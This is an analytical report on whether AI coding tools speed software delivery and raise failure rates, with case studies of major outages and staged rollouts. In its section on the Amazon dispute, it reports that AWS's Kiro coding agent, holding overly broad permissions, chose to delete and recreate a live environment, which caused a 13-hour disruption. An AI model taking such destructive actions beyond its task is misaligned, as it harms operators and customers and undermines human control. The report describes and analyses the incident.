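This evidence has limited bearing on staged deployment. A release on GitHub is a published version of a project, and publishing one requires no canary or bake time. Demirer and colleagues find that the bottleneck is human attention. Their study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use or sell to large customers, which includes most services with long rollouts.

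The opposing view starts from the same observation about missing software. Much code never goes to a large group of users, so the minimum lead time that stages impose doesn't apply to it. Spotify says that anyone at the company can now prototype an app feature in minutes instead of days or weeks, and that its chief executive does so too. A prototype runs on its author's own device, and if it crashes, the author fixes it and starts again.

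Internal tools and research code are in a similar position. If a program has ten users in one office, a canary can't be smaller than 10% of them, and ten people produce too few requests for a useful comparison. Asking a colleague whether the change works makes more sense. A researcher's script may run only once, to produce a table or a chart. For such code, "everything else" in the formula is close to zero, so a tool that writes code ten times as fast gets the result almost ten times as soon.

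Writing code faster can also help companies with long rollouts. A team that can try ten versions of an idea in an afternoon may find out that nobody wants it before any of them enters the pipeline. The change it ships instead still needs five days to reach everyone, but the company has avoided a month of building and deploying the wrong thing. Lead time doesn't include this gain because it is measured only from when a developer merges a change.

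Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this question for research. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests. If these findings hold, writing code was only one of the constraints on research, and choosing the right question and judging the result are still slow. Prototypes that people like also create more work downstream. Spotify now has 76% more proposed code changes to review and says its bottleneck has moved from coding to decisions.

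The two positions differ more on which code matters most than on how deployment works. A staged rollout delays each improvement to shared services such as payments, cloud storage or search by days, but it doesn't delay tools that a few people write for themselves. Counts of commits or releases can't show how much of AI's benefit comes from each kind of software, because the public data leaves out companies' internal software.

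A delay of days is also small compared with the years a clinical trial takes, so the slow steps before the merge, such as deciding what to build and reviewing it, are stronger evidence that organisations set the pace. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat any of these steps as fixed. They criticise people who stop once they have found a bottleneck, and would ask whether the slow step can safely go faster. Amazon asked that question when it found that 14 days of a 16-day process were spent waiting.

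## Are AI-assisted changes arriving faster, and do they fail more often?

AI-assisted development has more than doubled the number of code changes Spotify merges each month, InfoQ reported after the company published an account of its engineering in September 2026. Doubling merges doesn't necessarily double deployments or raise the share of deployments that fail. Few companies publish all three figures (merges, deployments and failure rate).

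### Merges and deployments at Spotify

A developer or an AI agent proposes a change by opening a *pull request*, and the change joins the main code once a reviewer or automatic check accepts it. Spotify's chief architect, Niklas Gustavsson, spoke about the company's use of AI in *Office Hours*, a series in which the AI company Anthropic interviews users of its coding tool. He said that Spotify's engineers open over 75% more pull requests, a rise he attributes directly to AI tools, and that Spotify makes roughly 4,500 production deployments a day.

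Nyfjord's *Beyond the Music*, an article on the website of the software company Splunk, gives an earlier count for Spotify, from about 2025, of more than 4,100 deployments a day and more than 2,700 engineers. Deployments have since risen by about 10%, but Spotify now has 2,900 engineers, so daily deployments per engineer have hardly changed (from 1.52 to 1.55).

If merged changes doubled while deployments rose by a tenth, the average deployment now carries about 1.8 times as many changes. Under the batch model, larger batches are more likely to contain a bad change. Batches may have grown less for most services, because both deployment counts are round numbers and some of the extra changes add hardly any deployments. For example, Spotify releases a week of merged changes to its mobile app at once.

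Ordinary scripts made most of Spotify's changes before coding agents became useful, doing work such as upgrading a library in thousands of components. In 2024 the company processed 652,000 automated pull requests, about 1,800 a day, and Nyfjord puts the ratio of automated to human contributions at three to one. To fix a serious security hole in the widely used Log4j library, the scripts updated 80% of Spotify's software in under 11 hours. By June 2026, Spotify had merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, the vast majority with no person involved. If the monthly count includes these changes, part of the doubling is routine maintenance.

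Spotify's figures also mix AI-written and AI-assisted changes. Gustavsson says AI authored 73% of pull requests, but in June the company described the vast majority as the work of a developer "working alongside an AI agent", which makes them AI-assisted. More than 99% of Spotify's engineers use AI coding tools every week, so the company has no comparable group without the tools and can compare its engineers only with their own earlier work.

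Gustavsson also estimates that getting an idea into production takes about an hour, compared with weeks or months a few years ago, though he adds that many ideas need long exploration first. Some early feedback comes from Spotify's own staff, so an idea that reaches production in an hour may not have reached every listener.

### What strained at Spotify

Singer, who heads technology at Spotify, names four areas that came under strain and says poor AI-written code was not among them. He blames the pace of change inside and outside the company.

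Automated maintenance was one of the four. After the shared-library upgrade passed its checks but failed in production, Spotify moved automated changes into working hours and began strengthening its safeguards and expanding its rollback capacity.

Another was the system that processes more than 500,000 new songs, videos, podcasts and audiobooks a day. On 24 June, three small problems coincided. A scheduled batch job competed with new episodes for machines, a recent quality improvement made each episode need more computing power, and a scheduling bug slowed processing by about 10%. Podcast episodes that normally appear within minutes took hours. A canary of any one of these changes might well have shown no problem, because the damage came from the combination. Singer says the causes were ordinary and Spotify's own. Spotify has since added monitoring of the whole process and more capacity,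 and it now runs batch jobs at a lower priority than new uploads.

AI contributed to the third strain indirectly, because demand for AI has used up spare computing capacity across the industry. When a Region fails, Spotify moves its traffic to another, and this year the shortage exposed users to problems that nobody used to notice. After an incident in May, the company doubled its reserved capacity at the *edge*, the part of its network that receives users' requests. It also accepts that less important services may not get enough capacity during a failover. Staged deployment needs spare capacity too, because some machines are out of service during each update.

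The fourth area is the mobile app, where each release can look healthy while small regressions accumulate. Suppose every weekly release makes the app start 0.5% more slowly, and the team's checks flag only a slowdown of at least 5% from one release to the next. Every release passes, but after a year the app starts about 30% more slowly. If each release contains twice as many changes and slows the app by 1%, it starts about 68% more slowly after a year, and every release still passes. A team can catch this decline by also comparing each release with one from several months earlier.

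Gustavsson says that Spotify has kept its quality metrics "neutral" while moving much faster, and that this took heavy investment in automated tests. Teams used to be able to look at every change to the software they owned, so some were careless about tests. Once automation began merging changes that the owners never saw, Spotify had to demand better tests, and its AI agents now rely on them. His account is compatible with Singer's finding that new problems tend to emerge in areas that existing metrics don't cover.

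The agents' own work has also improved. Gustavsson recalls that adding an AI judge to check the output of Spotify's coding agent raised the success rate of its pull requests from roughly 20–30% to 80%. Spotify later removed the judge because newer models had made it unnecessary.

### Agents' share of deployments and of public code

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, has published the clearest count of deployments by AI agents. At its June 2026 conference, it announced that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from under 3% six months earlier. A separate Vercel post gives an intermediate figure of over 30%, when weekly deployments had doubled in three months. An update to that post puts the share at more than 50% in September, so growth may have slowed after June.

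Vercel credits agents with driving the doubling in deployments, but people also contributed. If weekly deployments rose from 100 to 200 and agents triggered 30% of the 200, agents would account for at most 60 of the extra 100 deployments and people for at least 40. The count is based on who started each deployment, not who wrote the change, so some of the deployments attributed to people may contain AI-written code.

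The count also includes previews, which users don't see. Vercel creates a *preview*, a working copy of the site at its own web address, for every commit (each saved version of the code). An agent that commits a change and then corrects it nine times before anyone merges it therefore produces ten previews. Vercel's figures are good evidence that agents are busy, but they don't measure how many changes reach users.

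The visible share is smaller in public code. Amplifying (2026), which publishes a daily index of coding agents, found signs of an agent on 17.8% of the 1,990 newest public pull requests on GitHub as of 1 December 2026. These pull requests all come from one short period and may not be typical, so the error could exceed the margin of about 1.7 percentage points for a random sample of that size. The true share is probably higher, since code that a developer copies from an AI tool may carry no mark. Many of these projects never run as an online service, so the share is weak evidence about production.

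Faros AI and Jellyfish, which sell tools for measuring software teams, both report that faster coding has not led to faster delivery. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* restates the company's earlier finding that AI assistants were associated with 98% more merged pull requests and 21% more completed tasks, while delivery by whole organisations stayed flat. Jellyfish's *The State of AI in Software Engineering Report* (2026) bases its conclusion on more than 130,000 developers at 670 companies in the first half of the year. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern on GitHub, where code changes grew six times as much as releases.

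### Measurements of failure

The best-known research on AI and failed deployments comes from DORA, a Google Cloud programme that surveys software teams. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 people, conducted from 13 June to 21 July 2025. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the result as higher throughput, often with lower stability.

The throughput finding was new. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) points out that DORA had linked AI use with lower throughput a year earlier. DORA linked AI use with greater instability in both years.

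DORA's *ROI of AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) defines throughput as a measure of "volume and velocity", and instability as a measure of reliability and of how often changes succeed. A team can therefore score higher on throughput by delivering more changes, delivering each one sooner, or both.

Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to teams making more changes without strong automated tests and fast feedback. Teams whose systems have loosely connected parts gain from AI, while teams with tightly connected systems and slow processes gain little or nothing. If this explanation is right, AI could make delivery less stable without writing worse code. DORA's respondents did associate AI with both better code quality and less stable delivery.

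The survey compares people's answers at one moment, so it cannot show whether AI caused the instability or whether teams that were already changing fast adopted AI sooner. It also predates the agents behind much of the recent growth. Gustavsson says he switched at the end of 2025 from an AI that completed his code to one he could give whole problems. Harvey (2026) still drew on the 2025 survey in *AI is an Amplifier*, a talk at the QCon London conference.

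DORA's 2026 report adds a calculator for estimating whether AI tools pay off. InfoQ (2026) describes a sample calculation in which a company's change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after it adopts AI, costing $344,000 in downtime. DORA chose both rates for the example and did not measure them, so they give a plausible size for the effect but are not evidence that it exists.

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses two years of data from the tools of 22,000 developers. According to the company's *Ten takeaways from the Acceleration Whiplash report*, the analysis covers more than 4,000 teams and compares the periods of lowest and highest AI use. Merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%, bugs per developer by 54%, the time changes spend in review by 441%, and incidents per pull request by 242.7%.

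These numbers are hard to reconcile. If each developer merges 16% more changes and has 54% more bugs, bugs per change rose by about a third. Yet incidents per change more than tripled, which would mean about four times as many incidents per developer. The moderate rise in bugs could cause that only if each bug had become far more dangerous. It is at least as likely that companies started recording incidents more thoroughly or that their systems became busier. Comparing an early period with a late one also captures everything else that changed in the meantime, a weakness Google warns about in canaries. Faros AI also sells software for measuring the effects of AI on engineering.

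DX, another seller of such software, reports a smaller effect in its second-quarter report, *State of AI Impact in Engineering*. Many organisations' change failure rates are as much as three percentage points away from a 4% industry benchmark, and DX concludes that AI amplified this volatility without creating it. Chance would produce some of this spread. An organisation with a true rate of 4% and 160 deployments would record a rate between 1% and 7% about 95% of the time. With 2,000 deployments, the recorded rate would usually be within about one point of 4%, so a three-point gap there would need another explanation. DX also found that code had become easier to maintain while engineers' confidence in changing it fell.

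The most direct claim about outages comes from a survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Undo questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with critical software in July and August 2026. Of these, 81% said their organisation had suffered at least one incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The leaders estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineers fully understand it, and 79% said release cycles were no faster than before AI.

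A company can easily have one such incident in six months even if its AI-assisted changes are very safe. If one in 600 of these changes causes an incident, a company that deploys 1,000 of them in that time has an 81% chance of at least one incident. That failure rate is under 0.2%, far below the 2.4% that ING found for all its changes. The survey therefore shows that incidents involving AI are common among companies, but not whether AI-assisted changes fail more often than others. The leaders also decided for themselves which incidents to link to AI.

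None of these studies follows individual AI-written changes into production and records which ones fail. DORA and Undo relied on what people reported, while the Faros AI and DX figures compare whole teams or organisations. To test directly whether AI-written changes fail more often, a company would have to record which changes AI wrote and trace incidents back to the changes that caused them.

### The Amazon dispute

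The best-known failures attributed to AI are two sets of outages at Amazon, which disputes much of the reporting on both. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times first reported a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in mid-December 2025, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, AWS's own coding agent, make changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Several employees told the newspaper it was the second recent disruption to involve AI tools. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent fix problems without human intervention.

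In a public rebuttal, Amazon said that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of AWS's 39 Regions, located in mainland China. It blamed a user error, a role with the wrong access permissions, and said that the same problem could occur with any tool or with manual work. It also said that it had received no customer inquiries about the disruption. Amazon nevertheless introduced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

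Amazon called the Financial Times' claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The article had already included Amazon's position that a second incident had happened but had not affected any AWS service that customers use. A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere within Amazon. The remaining disagreement is about which part of the company it affected.

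The two accounts of the December incident mostly agree on the facts: someone gave a role too much access, and an agent used it to do something destructive. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show that a person would have. The error also differs from the failed deployments that stages are meant to contain, because an agent that can delete a live environment directly doesn't have to pass a one-box stage first. Its permissions determine how much damage it can do, and peer review before production access adds a check on those permissions.

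The second dispute concerned Amazon's shopping site. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, recounts a Financial Times report of four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing account details and prices. An internal document for a meeting about the outages initially listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

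CNBC also obtained internal documents in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the site's infrastructure, wrote that its availability had not been good recently and that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to deployments that affect the most important parts of the shop. Press reports described a new rule requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes.

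Amazon responded that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, that AWS was not affected, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI were false. It described the meeting as a routine weekly review and noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

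Much of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in wording and period. The deleted line was about AI-*assisted* changes since the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's denial was about AI-*written* code in incidents from a single week. The case of the engineer who followed an AI tool's bad advice fits both statements, because the tool influenced the engineer but wrote no code. The contradiction over the approval rule is real, unless the "controlled friction" applied to every change to critical systems, whether a person or AI wrote it. That would fit both Treadwell's note and Amazon's denial, though neither confirms it.

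Amazon also says that its systems let an engineering team's user error have a broader impact than it should have. If so, fixing the outdated wiki would prevent that particular mistake, but limiting how much a single error can affect would reduce the damage from later mistakes, whatever their cause.

### More changes, worse changes, more outages

The evidence that developers are producing more changes is strong up to the point of merging. Spotify, Faros AI and Demirer and colleagues all measured increases in different populations, ranging from 16% per developer to 180%. The evidence that more changes reach production is thinner and comes mainly from Spotify, where deployments rose by about a tenth. Extra changes can also reach production without more deployments. Meta kept its release schedule and put several times as many changes into each release, so at large companies the extra changes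 probably do reach users, in bigger batches.

DORA found an association between AI use and instability, and Faros AI's customers saw a rise in bugs. Both findings suggest that a larger share of changes may fail, but three causes would produce the same data. AI might write faultier code, reviewers with longer queues might miss more faults, or larger batches might make deployments fail more often even if each change is as safe as before. DORA's respondents reported better code quality, which makes the last two more likely. The claim that AI-written code itself fails more often in production remains unproven.

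Few teams could tell from their own records whether AI-assisted changes fail more often. Distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 6% one takes about 8,100 deployments in each group, by the formula for comparing error rates. A team that makes ten deployments of each kind a day would need more than two years. Spotify, at 4,500 deployments a day, would need under four days if they were evenly split. Engineers also choose which work to give to AI, so a fair comparison would have to match changes of similar size and risk.

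More changes would cause more failures even if each change were no more likely to fail. The table shows monthly failed deployments at a company that starts with 1,000 deployments a month, using DORA's two assumed rates.

| Change failure rate | 1,000 deployments | 1,100 deployments | 2,000 deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 55 | 100 |
| 6% | 60 | 66 | 120 |

Doubling deployments adds 50 failures, while raising the failure rate by one percentage point adds 10. Honeycomb's experience, in which incidents grew roughly in proportion to changes, fits the first case. If Spotify's 10% growth in deployments is typical of large companies, the effect of volume alone is small, and larger batches matter more. Undo's survey and the Amazon incidents show that AI tools have played a part in real outages, but not that outages have become more frequent. The jump in incidents at Faros AI's customers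 doesn't establish this either, because better record-keeping could explain some of it. A rise in outages is therefore likely but has not yet been measured.

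## What do recent outages show about stages that were skipped and stages that were passed?

Companies' reports on single outages help explain how one fault reached so many users at a company that deploys in stages, though they cannot show whether AI tools have made outages more frequent. In several large outages since 2024, the company staged its code but sent a faulty settings or data file everywhere at once. In others, the change had gone through its stages, and the fault appeared later or in a form that nobody was measuring.

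None of the companies blamed AI-written code. Castro (2026) reported in *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* that Microsoft ruled out AI agents as the cause of its November 2026 failure.

### Files that travelled faster than code

Many programs read settings, rules and lists from files while they run. Operators can replace these files without installing a new version of the program, so they often send them through a quicker release process. But the program still has to process each file, and a bad one can crash it as completely as bad code can.

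The best-known case is the outage caused by CrowdStrike, a security company whose software runs deep inside Windows on its customers' computers. Customers could hold back new versions of the program, but CrowdStrike sent files describing new attacks to every connected machine at once. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it released a file that used 21 input values, while the installed program supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing value and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time Microsoft estimates about 8.5 million machines had failed.

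According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, the mismatch had been in the program for months. Earlier files accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to read that value. A flaw in installed code that does no harm until some input or condition reaches it is called a *latent fault*. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages too and lets customers choose when to receive them. If it had sent the July file to 1% of the machines first, the crashes would have appeared within minutes, and roughly 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

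Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 also combined a hidden fault with data that spread quickly. Two weeks earlier, Google had added code to Service Control, the system that checks whether a customer's request is within its quota. According to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), the code went out region by region. The new part ran only if a certain kind of policy existed, and none did during the rollout, so every stage passed without running the lines that later failed.

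At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Quotas apply worldwide, so the database copied the policy to every Region within seconds. The new code read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the failing code everywhere within about 40 minutes. Most Regions were stable within two hours, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*, a collection of outage summaries by a company that sells incident-management software. The large us-central1 Region took longer because many servers restarted and requested the same data at once. The full incident lasted 7 hours and 27 minutes, according to the copy of Google's status page in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025).

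ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google as saying that a feature flag would have allowed it to catch the problem in staging. That is true only if someone had tested the flag with a policy of the new kind that contained blank fields. Without such a policy, turning on the flag would have left the failing lines unused, as the original rollout did. If the bad policy had then arrived a month after the flag was on everywhere, every Region would still have crashed.

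Another of Google's commitments was to copy global data in increments, with time to detect problems, even where the business wants the data everywhere at once. Customers may then have different quotas in different Regions for a while, but a few minutes of inconsistent quotas do far less harm than hours of failed requests. Google also planned to let requests through when Service Control's checks fail.

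### Two failures at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which runs a network that protects and speeds up other companies' websites, had two such outages within three weeks. On 18 November 2025 its engineers were changing access permissions on a database, one part at a time. Every five minutes, a program queried the database to build a file that helps Cloudflare distinguish bots from people. On the parts with the new permissions, the query returned duplicate rows, which made the file exceed a limit in the software that read it, and that software crashed.

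Cloudflare had staged the database change but sent the file that depended on it to its whole network within minutes. Staging the database change also made the fault harder to diagnose. When the query that generated the file ran on a part of the database that still had the old permissions, it produced a good file. The network therefore repeatedly recovered and failed again, and engineers first suspected an attack.

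Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes. The company's first postmortem, which included the slower recovery of other services, put the return to normal almost six hours after the first errors.

On 5 December, the main change at Cloudflare was again moving in stages when a smaller one that seemed harmless went everywhere at once. The main change protected against a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and an internal testing tool could not handle it. Engineers turned the testing tool off through a global settings system that reached every server within seconds, which led some old code to look up an object that did not exist. For about 25 minutes, Cloudflare failed to serve traffic for 28% of the applications behind its network.

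Cloudflare responded with a programme to make failures smaller, which it completed in 2026. It describes a new system, Snapstone, that packages a settings change and releases it the way the company releases software, progressively and with health checks and automatic rollback. Teams can use Snapstone for any kind of settings, including data files like the one involved in the November outage and control flags like the one involved in December's. Cloudflare says settings changes are now released this way "in most cases", so some may still be released instantly.

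Cloudflare also changed how its software handles a file it cannot read. The software now keeps using the last good file. If it has none, it either lets traffic through with fewer features or blocks it, whichever does less harm. When a bot detector lets traffic through, some bots get in, but most customers would prefer that to having their sites go down.

Cloudflare expects that the same November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its systems caught it. This is plausible because the fault appeared as soon as the software loaded the file. The switching between good and bad files would also matter less, because each new file would go through its own canary. Cloudflare also says that the coding rules it has written, which AI reviewers enforce, would have stopped both outages before the merge. This claim is harder to assess, because engineers who already know the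 cause of an outage can easily write a rule that forbids it. The test will be whether the rules catch new kinds of faults.

Cloudflare still releases often with the new stages in place. It has split the system that runs its customers' own programs into independent copies for different groups of customers, and changes reach free customers first. In one seven-day period it started more than 50 deployments of that system, often with several releases moving through their waves at once.

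### Stages that existed on paper

In the outages at CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare, the companies had no stages for the kind of change that caused the damage. In some of Microsoft's older outages, stages existed but the change bypassed them. In November 2014, for example, a software patch brought down parts of Azure around the world. Microsoft admitted that it had not followed its standard protocol of applying changes in incremental batches, according to the trade magazine Redmond Channel Partner (2014).

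In 2020 Microsoft's deployment system itself failed. It normally sent changes through five rings over several days, starting with a ring that held no customer data, then one with only Microsoft's own users, and then customers. A latent fault stopped the system from reading its instructions correctly, and it sent a change to all the rings at once, according to the Microsoft report quoted in TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*.

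A company can prevent a repeat of the 2014 outage by having the pipeline enforce the stages, so that an engineer in a hurry cannot skip them. Guarding against a repeat of the 2020 failure requires a second, independent limit. For example, each server could reject a new version unless a separate service confirms that the earlier ring has finished its bake. If each system fails in one deployment in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in one deployment in 100 million.

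### Waits shorter than the fault

Azure Front Door, which delivers websites and applications through Microsoft's servers around the world, failed for more than eight hours from 15:41 UTC on 29 October 2025. Microsoft said in a preliminary review, summarised in CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, that a software defect had let a faulty customer configuration past its safety checks.

Microsoft's later, fuller review describes something closer to a rollout that moved through its stages too quickly. The new settings entered a pre-production stage at 15:36 and had reached most of the network by 15:39. The system waited about a minute between stages, and its measurements looked healthy each time, but a server didn't crash until about five minutes after it received the settings. The first crashes came at 15:41, and by 15:43 they had spread to every site.

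As with the memory leak, the waits were too short for the fault to appear. With five stages and one-minute waits, the rollout would finish before the first server crashed. With six-minute waits, servers in the first stage would crash and the other four stages would never receive the settings. A full rollout would take half an hour instead of five minutes, a minor delay for most settings.

The automatic rollback failed for the same reason. Front Door updated its snapshot of the "last known good" settings whenever a rollout ended with healthy measurements, as this one had, so the snapshot contained the fault too. Engineers had to remove the bad data from the snapshot before they could send it out, and they began at 17:40, two hours after the first crashes. They then brought servers back gradually so that returning traffic would not overwhelm the first ones to recover, and the outage ended at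 00:05. Microsoft has since added validation and rollback controls.

A team can protect itself by waiting much longer than the rollout requires before calling a version good. It could also keep several older snapshots, including one from the day before.

### Three months of clean running at Microsoft 365

The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 is the clearest case of a change that worked in production for a long time before it failed. In July, Microsoft installed a Windows fix on its gateway servers, which handle connections to Exchange Online, its email service, and to many other Microsoft 365 services. The fix passed load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

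The fault was a form of *lock contention*. When several processor cores need the same piece of memory, one core locks it and the rest wait. More cores can end up waiting on servers that have more of them, and under heavy load the queue used up the server's processor and memory. Microsoft had tested mostly on machines with fewer cores. The fault also existed only in a configuration that Exchange Online used, so it could not have appeared on ordinary Windows computers.

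In its final report, Microsoft (2026) names three conditions that exposed the fault: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the Exchange gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Together these conditions were within normal limits, and servers without the defect would have handled them. The preliminary report had instead attributed the reduced capacity to an unrelated fault the day before, and put the loss at nearly 14% of the servers. Losing that many servers would leave each remaining one with about 16% more traffic, before any Teams traffic arrived.

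The failure then spread through a safety feature that automatically moved traffic from locked-up servers to healthy ones, which then locked up too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). Barriers between regions should have contained the failure but did not, and the preliminary report gave no reason.

The dangerous combination arose once in a little over 100 days. If it arises at random at about that rate, a 24-hour bake has a 1% chance of including it, and a bake would need to last about 300 days for a 95% chance. One occurrence is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but no reasonable estimate would make a bake of a few days likely to catch the fault. Microsoft could have found it much sooner by sending more than peak traffic to one of its newest servers, which would have created the condition instead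 of waiting for it.

Moving Teams traffic was also a change to production, although nobody had installed any code. The move happened automatically in the US evening, about 15 hours before the outage, and caused no trouble overnight. A 12-hour bake, like the one AWS uses for its first wave, would have ended about three hours before the servers failed. A 24-hour bake on part of the traffic would have included the US peak. Operators often cannot wait that long, because they usually move traffic when something else has failed, but they can limit how much arrives at once.

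Keeping some servers on the old version would not have been enough either, unless the system had also limited the traffic sent to them. If a fifth of the gateways had never received the July fix, they would have survived the fault but then faced up to five times their normal traffic as the others failed. Limiting them to what they could handle would have meant turning away four users in five at the height of the failure, but the rest would still have had service, and engineers could have used the healthy servers as evidence of what was wrong.

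Charles Lamanna, a senior Microsoft executive, said that the company's normal rollbacks, staged releases and feature flags could not quickly reverse the fix. Returning the servers to their June version would have removed three months of later changes along with it. Engineers instead wrote a new update that restored the old behaviour of the affected code. They took servers offline in groups, updated and restarted them, and returned them to service a group at a time, according to Noureen (2026), in *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage*. Before that, servers that came back online had been collapsing under the waiting traffic.

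The outage began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November, and the update to repair it started going out 15 hours later, at 07:20 the next day. Webmail took another seven hours to return to normal worldwide. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report, dates the end of the impact to 16:10 on 13 November, nearly 24 hours after the outage began. Microsoft did not declare the incident resolved until the 14th.

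Microsoft now aims to resolve worldwide incidents within an hour. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After 24-Hour Outage* (2026) reports that it also wants to stop a problem in one region from spreading and plans to use AI agents to help engineers analyse health data. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had completed nine corrective steps and planned 13 more.

Fixing a fault within an hour is a demanding goal, because engineers would have to diagnose the fault, then prepare and install a repair, in less time than AWS's pipeline spends on its first machine. The goal is realistic mainly for faults that engineers can reverse without writing new code. A team could keep a feature flag on each risky piece of code for months after the rollout and use it to restore the old behaviour in minutes. But the old code would then stay in the program and need regular testing, because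 a path that nobody has used since July may fail in November.

Staged deployment can slow the spread of fixes as well as faults. Radar Digital's *Microsoft declares Code Red after Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes internal Microsoft memos showing that an urgent fix in another incident took up to six days to reach every region.

### Faults that the measurements missed

Microsoft's servers stopped responding, so the failure was obvious once it began. In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic described three overlapping faults that made its Claude models give worse answers that August and September while requests kept succeeding. Like the other companies here, Anthropic released changes to small canary groups first.

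From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a future version with a longer memory. This fault affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers then made it worse, and it affected 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A second fault, a wrong setting on another group of servers, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. In late August, a change to Anthropic's own code exposed a third, a latent fault in a compiler, which is a program that translates code for the chips.

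Anthropic wrote that its evaluations did not capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random, inconsistent decline.

The formula for comparing two error rates shows why an average could hide the first fault. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly and the wrong servers lower this to 60%.

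| What the team compares | Difference in accuracy | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, 0.8% of them affected | 0.16 percentage points | about 980,000 |
| All requests, 16% of them affected | 3.2 percentage points | about 2,600 |
| The wrong servers with the right ones | 20 percentage points | about 80 |

No test set of normal size would detect the fault from the average score in its early weeks. A team that scored each kind of server separately could detect it with fewer than a hundred answers. AWS gives a single new machine its own alarms for the same reason. But engineers would have to guess beforehand that the type of server matters, and there are many other ways to divide the traffic.

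Users were better able to notice the problem than the average suggests. Routing was "sticky", so a person whose first message went to a wrong server was likely to have later messages go there too. Some people therefore got many bad answers in a row and others got none. The complaints were good evidence but looked contradictory when engineers read them together.

Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations, run them continuously on its production systems, and build better tools for investigating users' complaints. Observing each stage for longer with the old measurements would have helped little, because they failed to detect the routing fault for weeks. The repair was also slow. Anthropic released the corrected routing on 4 September, but it didn't reach the last cloud platform until 18 September.

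### Changes that a rollback cannot reverse

Some faults cause damage that operators can't undo, even if they catch the fault at the first stage. After CrowdStrike withdrew its file, many machines kept crashing at startup before they could download the corrected version, so people had to repair them by hand. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million machines would take more than two million hours. The Microsoft 365 outage also did lasting harm. Some delayed messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired, and their senders received failure notices, according to a report by the technology site Neowin, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

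In ordinary deployments, the most common changes that a rollback can't undo are changes to stored data. Suppose an online shop keeps each customer's name in one field and wants to split it into a first name and a family name. The new version converts each record it handles and deletes the old field. After an hour-long canary with 1% of customers, engineers notice that the program has mangled names with three words. They roll back, which protects the other 99% of customers, but the old version cannot read the converted records and the original names are gone. If the last backup is from midnight and engineers find the fault at 15:00, restoring those customers' records from it also discards 15 hours of their other changes, such as new addresses.

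Teams can avoid this with a longer version of AWS's two-step method for file formats, in which the destructive step comes last:

1. Add the two new fields to the database, empty. The old program ignores them.
2. Deploy a version that writes both the old field and the new ones but still reads the old one.
3. Copy the existing names into the new fields and check the results.
4. Deploy a version that reads the new fields and still writes both.
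5. Deploy a version that stops writing the old field.
6. Delete the old field.

Up to the fourth step, the team can return to any earlier version without losing data, because the old field is still complete and up to date. If the check in the third step finds mangled names, the team corrects the copying program and runs it again from the originals. After the fifth step the old field starts to go out of date, and the sixth deletes it, so the longest wait should come just before the fifth.

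This method multiplies the lead time because every step except the copying changes production and needs to go through the stages. At AWS's four to five business days per rollout, five rollouts in a row take 20 to 25 business days, or four to five weeks. Faster coding would not shorten that, though other changes can still go through the pipeline in the meantime.

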